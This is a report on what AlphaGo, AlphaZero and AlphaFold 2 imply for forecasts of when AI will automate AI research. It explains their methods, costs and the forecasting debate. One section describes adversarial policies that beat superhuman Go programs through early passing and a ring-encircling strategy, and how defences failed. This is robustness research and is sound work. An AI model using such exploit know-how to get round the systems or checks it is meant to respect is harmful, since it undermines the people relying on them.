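# What AI successes in games and protein structure say about when AI will automate AI research

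## The argument and the terms it uses

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes artificial intelligence systems more capable. Researchers devise training methods, write the code to try them, run experiments and argue about what the results mean. AI systems already do some of this work at the companies that build them, and forecasters disagree about when they will do all of it. The date matters because systems that build their own successors could greatly speed up progress and leave people less able to follow or correct it.

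Forecasters often cite two precedents. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), says the win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence had been an open problem for fifty years when, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it accurately enough for experimental biologists to use.

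People drew opposite lessons from these wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed a later version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games and passed the best players after three days. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general design can overtake centuries of human skill very fast. His opponent in that debate, the economist Robin Hanson, had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to count for more. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) found AlphaGo unexceptional. It argued that a program that trained on one game and then played many would have been impressive, and that without results like that, progress looked too slow to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, within ten years.

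Hassabis's anniversary essay traces a path from AlphaGo through AlphaFold towards AGI. But in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation published the same year (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls asking the right question the hardest part of science and says AI systems do not yet have that kind of creativity.

### How the systems learn

In machine learning, a program adjusts its own internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than following rules that engineers wrote for the task. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. AlphaGo learned partly in this way, by playing against copies of itself (self-play).

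A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski says that prediction alone can reach roughly the level of what people can write, and describes two later additions that raised this limit. From 2022, companies also trained models on human ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to roughly what people can recognise as good. From 2024, they added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can grade exactly, so this part of the training no longer depended on human judges. Demski notes that this last step directly improves a model only on the gradable problems, and that any benefit elsewhere depends on how well the model generalises. Much of the disagreement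 below is about how large that benefit is.

### Terms

A constrained task, such as a crossword, has a goal, permitted actions and scoring that are fixed before the work begins. In open-ended research, choosing the question and deciding what would count as success are part of the work.

A verifier is any procedure that reliably determines whether an answer is right, such as the rules of Go, a measured protein structure, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei contrasts a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test for health benefits.

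A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing AI systems. It tests only some of what real work requires, much as a driving test covers only some of what a driver faces over a winter.

Transfer means that success on one problem makes success on another easier. The benefit may come through the same trained system, the same method, or the people and tools involved in the earlier work. In his 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, published in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman uses tennis to illustrate the limits of transfer. A player who wins the French Open may well win Wimbledon, but nobody would expect that player to compete in the Tour de France.

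A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A good one spreads probabilities over a range of years rather than naming a single date.

### The argument from favourable structure

One reason for caution compares the problems AI has solved with the work it has yet to take over.

1. Go and protein structure prediction had favourable structure, meaning the features that make a problem easy to attack with machine learning: mainly a clear objective, plentiful data or a simulator, and cheap trials.
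2. Both problems received unusual effort and money.
3. Open-ended AI research lacks that structure.
4. So success at Go and protein structure is weak evidence about when AI will automate open-ended AI research.

Hassabis himself supplies the best support for premise 1. He told Manyika that DeepMind looks for a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. The famous successes are therefore a filtered sample. DeepMind went looking for problems of this kind and found them, which is good research strategy and a poor way to learn how AI does on problems in general. (He adds that a lot of problems turn out to fit.)

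Both cases support Premise 2. Yudkowsky remarked that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's rare expertise, or both, although he drew the opposite conclusion from the case. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over three or four decades with very expensive equipment. But the premise gives less reason for caution about AI research than about most other fields, because AI research has plenty of money and attention. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that OpenAI has announced the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

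The argument depends most on premise 3, which is true of only some AI research. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research engineers, who write code, keep experiments running and fix bugs, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, choose among ideas, allocate scarce computing power and puzzle over unexpected results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The engineering tasks are more like games. Even so, Ryan Greenblatt, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), judges that little of what AI companies now do both takes few resources to check and needs no new ideas. Their experiments tend either to take a lot of resources to evaluate or to require research taste, which is skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments.

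Even if all its premises are true, the argument only removes a reason to expect automation soon, without giving a reason to expect it late. Someone who accepts it could still expect automation soon on other grounds, such as direct measurements of what AI contributes at AI companies.

### The argument from unseen obstacles

The other reason for caution, which doesn't depend on the comparison with Go, is that a benchmark can reveal only the obstacles in its own tasks. An obstacle here is something an AI system cannot yet do but must be able to do before it can take over the work in question. Open-ended work may contain many more obstacles than a benchmark does, and some may become apparent only after earlier ones are overcome. A high score therefore doesn't show how close AI is to taking over that work.

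Newman's example is the self-driving car. Engineers could not send a car onto real roads to learn about windblown rubbish until it could keep to its lane, and the car could not cover enough miles to encounter fire crews until it could handle rubbish. He knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Newman was writing in 2023 and expected AGI to take decades. That forecast now looks wrong in some respects, but the pattern he described does not depend on his timeline.

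OpenAI later built a benchmark called GDPval from realistic office tasks, with the help of hundreds of experts. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, models matched industry professionals on it soon after its release, but the effects on the economy stayed small. There is a gap between doing the tasks and doing the jobs, though slow adoption by employers could explain part of it as easily as missing abilities could.

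The two arguments can fail separately. People can test the argument from favourable structure by checking how much of AI research has a usable verifier, since it concerns known features of problems. The argument from unseen obstacles concerns difficulties nobody has met yet, so no inventory of research tasks could refute it. If somebody devised a trustworthy way to score research ideas with little time or compute, premise 3 would be harder to defend, but a sceptic could still expect some further difficulty to appear.

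That resilience is also a weakness. Toner and colleagues point out that when no major bottleneck has appeared, observers can hardly tell whether none exists or whether one has yet to slow progress. They found the same problem among people who expect fast progress, who tend to regard each visible bottleneck as a minor software problem that will soon be solved.

### The case for taking the successes seriously

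People who expect automation soon can accept that Go was an unusually convenient problem and still argue that the set of convenient problems keeps growing. AlphaGo first learned from human games, AlphaGo Zero learned without them, and AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi. Hassabis adds two later systems to this series: AlphaProof, which combined that method with language models to prove mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which searches through computer code for better algorithms. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 episode *Eric Jang* calls AlphaGo the cleanest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play. If those are general ingredients of intelligence, the convenience of Go explains why they worked there early and gives no reason to expect them to work only there.

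People can also create favourable structure. Wei gives the examples of an answer key, which makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests, which makes a program quick to check. In both cases, people produce the verifier by doing work beforehand. Protein structure prediction fits this description fairly well, because people had to measure those 150,000 structures first. On this view, the effort in premise 2 helped to create the favourable structure in premise 1, and companies can spend in the same way on AI research. One company employee at the workshop described using AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models.

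AI research may be easier to score than most science. Its experiments run on computers, and many of its results are numbers, such as a model's prediction error or the computing power needed to reach a given error. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Greenblatt has doubts about how much research is easy to check today, but he thinks AI that is extremely good at such work could still speed up AI research enormously, for instance by getting large improvements from small experiments. As he understands it, much current progress also comes from fairly uninteresting research, where very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would help a lot.

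Demski responds to the worry about unseen obstacles by arguing that researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again, so they don't have to foresee every difficulty. AI doesn't have to overcome every obstacle either, as long as it gets good enough at the work that speeds up the removal of the rest. Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, because he thinks most researchers never have even one idea of the kind that is missing, and that ten times the spare time would not yield ten times as many. Although both were looking at the same systems, Demski gave roughly even odds to rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029, according to Benson-Tilsen, who himself put under 4% on the companies' existing work leading to AGI by 2030.

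### Three endpoints

Some disputes about timelines arise because people are forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events a timeline may refer to, from the first system with a given ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. This report uses three of them.

The nearest endpoint is AI that speeds up AI research while people remain in charge of it. AI already does this, but how large the speedup is remains an open question. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from an outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic that AI has raised the pace of progress there to 1.7 times its historical level. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since staff time is only one limit on progress. Neither argument for caution has much force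 against this endpoint, because an AI that could do only constrained tasks would still save researchers a great deal of work.

The next is AI that replaces AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues put this at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is well beyond the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI that replaces researchers has to choose the research questions itself, and both arguments apply in full.

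Even "replaces" needs a careful definition. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, warns that once the expected wait is only a few years, changing the definition can double or triple a median forecast. She distinguishes three levels. At adequacy, machines can make some progress with no people at all. Farm machinery still cannot do this, since tractors would stand idle without farmers. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people. At supremacy, people only get in the way, as a human partner does for a chess computer. Her own measure of full automation is that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed, which is a little beyond parity.

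The last endpoint is AI that matches or beats people at nearly everything. Hassabis's AGI belongs here, as does Lifland and colleagues' Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Some forecasters expect this endpoint soon after AI replaces human AI researchers, because the AI systems doing the research would quickly build it. Others at the workshop doubted that skill at AI research would transfer so easily to medicine, manufacturing or running a company. Those fields may need data that AI companies do not have and physical experiments that must be run one after another.

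## How Go was solved and what the method needed from the game

The argument from favourable structure begins with the claim that Go suited machine learning unusually well. A feature of the game can only have helped if some step of the winning programs relied on it, so checking the claim means going through those steps.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The first player has 361 points to choose from, and a game played to the end takes up to 300 moves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the roboticist Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, puts the number of possible continuations at very roughly 361³⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. No computer can search them all. Chess programs had coped with a milder form of this problem by estimating who is ahead with formulas that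 experts wrote and tuned over decades. Nobody managed to write a good formula for Go because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, influence, territory and the survival of a group of stones all depend on the wider board.

### Two estimates and a search

Strong human players see quickly which few moves deserve thought and roughly who is winning, so they don't have to work through a game to its end. AlphaGo gets both judgements from neural networks, which are layered programs with millions of adjustable numbers. The policy estimate, P(s,a), gives each legal move a in position s a probability of being a good choice, which lets the program ignore most moves. The value estimate, v(s), is how likely the player is to win from s, which lets the program stop looking long before the game is over.

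A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search puts the estimates to work. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running many short simulations, each with four steps:

1. Selection: the program walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest score under the rule below.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
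3. Evaluation: the network estimates the new position's value and the probabilities of the moves that could follow.
4. Backup: the program carries the value back up the path and updates the running average of every move along it, reversing the value at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss.

The selection score of a move is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that took the move, N(s) is the number of simulations that went through the position, N(s,a) is the number of those that took the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first part favours moves that have done well so far, while the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but that have had few simulations.

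Suppose N(s) is 100, c is 1 and Q is a chance of winning. One move has an average of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.4 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.55 + 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.60. Another has an average of 0.45, a policy probability of 0.2 and 5 visits, so its score is 0.45 + 0.2 × 10/6, or about 0.78. The next simulation goes through the second move. If its average stays at 0.45, its score drops with every visit, and after eight more visits the program returns to the first move. If the extra visits lead to better results, the average rises and the program keeps exploring the second move.

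When the simulations are finished, the visit counts serve as votes, and in a serious match the program plays the move with the most.

### Training the network on its own search

Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities are usually better than the network's initial ones, so the network can be trained to match them. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but half of the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero runs for each move go through it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 0.5. The next search starts from better probabilities, so the same number of simulations leads to better moves.

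The program plays both sides of a game in this way. For every position it stores the search's move probabilities, π, and once the game is over it adds the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce a single quantity called the loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it in essentially this form:

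l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term sums over the legal moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, equal the search's. The last term, weighted by a small constant λ, keeps the network's internal numbers from growing large, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games. The updated network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

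Much of the method's efficiency comes from that second term. Jang compares it with a cruder scheme that reinforces every move the winner made. In Jang's example, two evenly matched copies play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one copy wins 51 of the games because of a single better move. The crude scheme rewards that move along with thousands of others that made no difference. AlphaGo Zero's scheme gives a separate correction for every position, including those in lost games.

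The search is not guaranteed to improve on the network, though. Jang explains that if a program resigns lost games early, it stops training on finished boards, and its value estimates for late positions get worse. The errors can then spread back up the search tree until the search recommends worse moves than the network alone would. He suggests forbidding resignation in a tenth of the games. The training loop therefore depends on regularly playing games through to a real final score.

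### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol was an earlier version that worked somewhat differently. It trained first on 30 million positions from expert human games and then through self-play. It had separate policy and value networks, and it evaluated a position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee by four games to one in March 2016.

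In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the playouts, merged the two networks into one, and learned through the loop above, starting from random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper of the same name, reports that it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It still had some help specific to Go. The game's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so the program could turn each training position into eight.

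AlphaZero did not use that trick. It learned chess, shogi and Go with nearly identical settings, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

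Silver and colleagues point out that Go suits their type of network especially well, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and concern neighbouring points. Chess suits it less well, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on where it stands. The method still worked in chess, so it did not need rules that fit the network so closely. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. However, AlphaZero played only three board games, which have nearly everything in common apart from such differences.

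### What each feature of Go contributes

Kurenkov's *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) lists Go's properties: there is no chance, moves are discrete, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, everything is visible, the rules are fully known, games come to an end, and simulating and scoring them is easy and takes little compute. The list also includes "single-agent", which is odd for a two-player game, although in self-play one network does make all the moves. Kurenkov concludes that Go has every property that makes learning easy and that its only real difficulty is the number of possible moves. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos took a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), calling games "a very, very unusual thing."

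A list like this makes every item look equally necessary. They aren't.

Full information matters because the search tree has to start from the current position. If part of that position is hidden, the program has no single position to search from. It could average over the possibilities, but that fails when an opponent draws conclusions from each move. In poker, for example, the value of a bet depends on what the other player thinks it reveals.

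The absence of chance matters much less. With dice, one move can lead to several positions, so the tree needs extra branches and the averages in the backup step take longer to settle, but this does little more than increase computing time. Quanta recounts that in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a program that taught itself backgammon, a dice game, and reached expert level.

Discrete moves are what make the selection rule work, since it relies on counting visits. A driver can turn a steering wheel to any angle, and a program choosing among angles would hardly ever try the same one twice. Every count would stay at zero or one, and the rule could no longer tell a neglected option from one it had tested thoroughly. (Sentences cause similar trouble, which is one reason language models don't simply copy AlphaGo.)

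Expansion needs exact rules because the program must work out what follows from a move, hundreds of times, without playing it. Chelsea Finn, who was then working on robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta that all the famous results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world." A robot arm could learn the basics in simulation, but it had to practice with real bottles to learn to screw on a cap. The requirement loosened with DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, which learned its own model of what each move would lead to and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. But it still learned that model from an enormous number of games played under the real rules.

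Go's unambiguous final score supplies z, which is needed to correct the value estimate. This score is the verifier in Go, but people had to adjust the scoring rules slightly before computers could use it. Human players finish by agreeing which stones are dead. Programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final board mechanically but sometimes require it to play on long after two people would have stopped. Quanta Magazine contrasts games with driving, where the car should arrive promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life. Domingos told the magazine that skill in writing down such a goal helps to distinguish great machine-learning researchers from average ones. AI research lacks a score like Go's, and if Domingos is right, supplying one is part of the job that a machine would have to take over.

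Finally, each game has to take little time and computing power, because self-play uses so many of them. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. A laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need more than 57,000 years to run that many. This feature and the final score look the hardest to do without.

### Games that lack some of these features

Poker needed a different kind of algorithm because players can't see their opponents' cards. Someone who bets only on strong hands reveals their strength by betting, so good players have to bluff at the right frequency, and a program must find a mixture of actions rather than a best move. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player Texas hold'em. It used self-play to compute such a mixture for a simplified version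 of the game, worked out more detailed strategies for the later betting rounds while it played, and fixed weaknesses overnight. The restriction to two players also mattered, because a two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

StarCraft II, a war video game, also hides information and is played in real time. In 2018 Quanta Magazine described it as still out of AI's reach, with thousands of moves per game and a map that players can see only where they have units. A year later DeepMind reported that its AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the players on the game's official European server. Tree search was impractical, so the developers needed another way to correct the network's choices. Jang explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they froze one opponent, trained a second program by trial and error to beat it, and used that program's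 choices as the corrections. They repeated this against a whole league of opponents so that the main program learned to compete with all of them. AlphaStar also started by learning from a large number of human games, and DeepMind capped the rate of its actions so that it could not win through speed alone.

Kurenkov had also said that the video game Dota 2 was far beyond the methods of the time because it lacks some of Go's convenient properties. OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, though with a reduced set of characters. His list of those properties explained well what made Go easy, but it was a poor guide to how long the next games would take.

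Diplomacy was a harder test. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so success depends on persuading people and judging their promises. Self-play alone prepares a program poorly for this, because copies of one program can settle into habits that no human player shares. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, combined a language model trained on the messages from about 40,000 human games with a planning system that kept its predictions close to how people play. Filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away its plans. Cicero played strongly, but well short of what AlphaZero achieved. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiating rounds, it scored more than twice the average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

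Making up for the missing features took new algorithms, human data and some narrowing of the task, and in these cases the delay was a few years at most. But all four games end with a result that nobody disputes. They show that AI can succeed without full information, turn-taking or even purely formal moves. They provide very little evidence about work that has no agreed score, which includes much open-ended research.

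### What it cost, and how the cost fell

The Go programs are also relevant to the claim that the famous successes took unusual effort. By Jang's account, the original work took a team of DeepMind scientists and millions of dollars. The AlphaZero paper has thirteen authors, and the system used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips just to generate games. The 4 TPUs mentioned in Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI are what AlphaGo Zero used to play, not to train. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, gives an estimate of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for its training, far more than for any other AI system of the period.

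The computing power required soon fell. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) estimates that DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go took about 41 TPU-years, and that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu's own program, KataGo, surpassed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu estimates the reduction at roughly 50-fold, while Jang puts KataGo's reduction at 40-fold.

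To see where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer training took. Removing the most useful one made training take 1.65 times as long. This technique had the network predict who would own each point of the board as well as who would win, which showed it the area it had misjudged. Wu's factors multiply to about 9, with techniques that could apply to many problems contributing a factor of 3.6 and those specific to Go a factor of 2.6. Wu attributes part of the rest of the saving to the shortness of the tests and to better engineering. Human knowledge of Go therefore still helped after AlphaGo Zero, which slightly supports Hanson's view. The general techniques also do not carry over automatically. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best way to divide computing time in Go, where finishing more of the long games helps, may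 not be the best way in chess.

Jang's rebuild was even cheaper. He had about $10,000 of donated computing time and spent roughly $4,000 on exploration and $3,000 on the final run. AI coding tools did much of the programming. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that his best network wins 77% of its games against a recent release of KataGo.

But that $3,000 is the price of catching up to existing programs. The version he put online learned by playing against KataGo, a very strong opponent that DeepMind's team didn't have, and when he gave the interview he was still checking whether his method could do the same from a random start. He says that being first always takes far more computing power. Forecasters who looked only at the 2026 price would badly underestimate what it took to get there first. From the 2017 price alone, they would have expected that only a few rich companies would continue to have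 strong Go programs.

His win rate may also be a poor measure of skill at Go, because a program trained against KataGo may have learned to beat KataGo in particular without learning to play Go well.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Yet most amateurs can beat the adversary, because it plays Go badly.

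The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring. After the researchers blocked that, a new adversary exploited a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo form a large ring around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger and loses the whole ring at once. Searching longer helps KataGo only partly, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use this strategy without a computer's help. Jang's 2026 remark that no human strategy seems able to beat programs of this type is therefore true only of ordinary play.

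The same attack works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and other programs, according to the project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The fault therefore probably lies in something they share.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of fixing this weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, adding ring positions to the program's training games, and the improved program never lost to the original adversary. After a little more training, however, the adversary was winning again, in 92% of games, with a slight variation on its old strategy. The second defense was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81% of games when the defender's search was set to a moderate length, though it did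 less well against longer searches. The third defense replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, but that program was also vulnerable to the ring strategy.

With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in nearly all its games. That method may still fail badly on groups that form rings, which a beginner can learn to judge correctly in minutes.

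These programs still beat professionals who play normally, but the weakness limits how much we can infer from a program's score. Although Go has an exact verifier and its programs had played many millions of games, researchers didn't find the ring attack until more than six years after the match with Lee, and they found it by deliberately looking for a way to make the program lose.

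## How protein structure prediction was solved and what was left over

A Go program can find out how good a move was by playing the game to its end. No program could check a predicted protein structure in a comparable way, so progress in structure prediction relied on known structures that people had spent decades collecting.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, made from twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids as input and returns a single structure, giving the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

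People often call this the protein folding problem, a name that covers several tasks. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built a competing method, lists five. They include finding the structure of a single chain, the structure of several chains bound together, the other shapes a protein can take, and the path by which it folds. He considers the single-chain task solved. AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished shape but not how the chain folds into it.

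AlphaFold also doesn't predict what a protein does once it has folded. Commenting on a post by adamShimi (2020), *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, John Wentworth argued that biologists mainly need to know which reactions a protein takes part in and how fast they run, and that its shape reveals little about either. He predicted that AlphaFold wouldn't make much difference to biology or medicine. Another commenter replied that knowing a protein's shape helps a lot in designing a molecule to block it.

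### From a sequence to a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the program in detail. AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences so that each row is one protein and each column is one position in the chain. It also looks up measured structures of close relatives, though it often predicts structures well without any.

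The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 87 touch in the folded protein, and one is large and the other small. If a mutation replaces the small one with a large one, the two no longer fit and the protein may stop working, unless another mutation replaces the original large one with a small one. Organisms with only one of the changes tend to die out, so in the surviving sequences columns 12 and 87 change together. A program that detects this pattern can infer that the two positions probably touch, although they are 75 places apart along the chain.

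Earlier methods, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of columns and gave the network those statistics. AlphaFold 2 works on the alignment itself. Its main network, the Evoformer, keeps one table for the alignment and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. In each of 48 successive blocks, the alignment table updates the pair table, and the pair table influences which parts of the alignment get the most weight.

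The pair table must describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All of them start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly shifts and turns them. It lets the chain break during this process so that it can correct one region without moving the rest. A physics program fixes impossible bonds at the end, but this doesn't make the structure measurably more accurate.

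AlphaFold 2 runs its network four times on each protein, feeding the output of each pass into the next. To see what the passes contribute, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to predict a structure after every block, which gave 192 snapshots per protein. The right fold appeared within the first few blocks for one protein, but for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging large pieces of the structure through most of the blocks.

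During training, the main penalty for a wrong structure is essentially the average, over every amino acid k and every atom i, of

min(c, ‖R_k⁻¹(x_i − t_k) − R\*_k⁻¹(x\*_i − t\*_k)‖)

Here x_i is the predicted position of an atom, t_k and R_k are the predicted position and orientation of an amino acid, and the stars mark the measured values. The program lays the prediction over the measured structure so that one amino acid matches exactly, calculates how far off all the atoms are, and repeats this for every other amino acid. The cap, c, stops one badly placed region from dominating the total. A mirror image of the right structure has all the right distances between atoms but scores badly on this measure.

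The network also estimates how accurate its prediction is around each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. Jumper and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The correlation was 0.76, and the estimates were neither too high nor too low on average. Biologists could therefore tell fairly well which predictions, or parts of predictions, to rely on.

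### The contest

Biologists could agree that AlphaFold 2 had succeeded because they already had a test they trusted. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run a contest every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to finish measuring a protein's structure provide the protein's sequence, entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. Entrants can't look up the answers because they haven't been published, and assessors may not compete in the parts they judge.

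The usual score, GDT_TS, is computed by laying the predicted structure over the measured one and averaging four percentages: the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. If those shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84. According to AlQuraishi, random predictions score around 20, predictions with a roughly correct overall fold score about 50, and only predictions that also get the small details right score above 90.

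Accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and difficult proteins still could not be predicted well, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. The first AlphaFold entered the CASP competition in 2018 and won. Entries were scored by adding up how far each prediction was above the average entry. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the next group 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. It had the best prediction for about a third of targets. AlQuraishi regarded this as ordinary academic progress at a faster rate.

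In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, a completely different design from the first AlphaFold, had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Its median error along the chain's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those were for chains that bind to others, and the other two were for proteins measured by a technique often used for flexible molecules. The targets were harder than in the previous few contests, so an easy year doesn't explain the result.

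### What DeepMind inherited

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*. *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank* reports that it held more than 140,000 by 2018, the year of AlphaFold 2's training cut-off. Many were repeat measurements, so the number of distinct proteins was nearer 100,000. Each structure had taken months or years of work. Hassabis told Manyika that the archive had "just about enough data."

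In 2014, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that a structure cost about $70,000 and that redoing some 90,000 of them would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* later put the figure for the whole archive at more than $13 billion, which it describes as conservative. DeepMind's final training run was small by comparison, using 128 TPU cores for about eleven days, although this leaves out all the experiments that led to the design.

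The unusual effort behind this success therefore came mostly from biologists, who were measuring proteins for their own reasons. The cell biologist Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, likewise credits decades of structural biology and earlier statistical methods before turning to DeepMind's contribution. A forecaster who counts only DeepMind's spending would miss nearly all of the cost.

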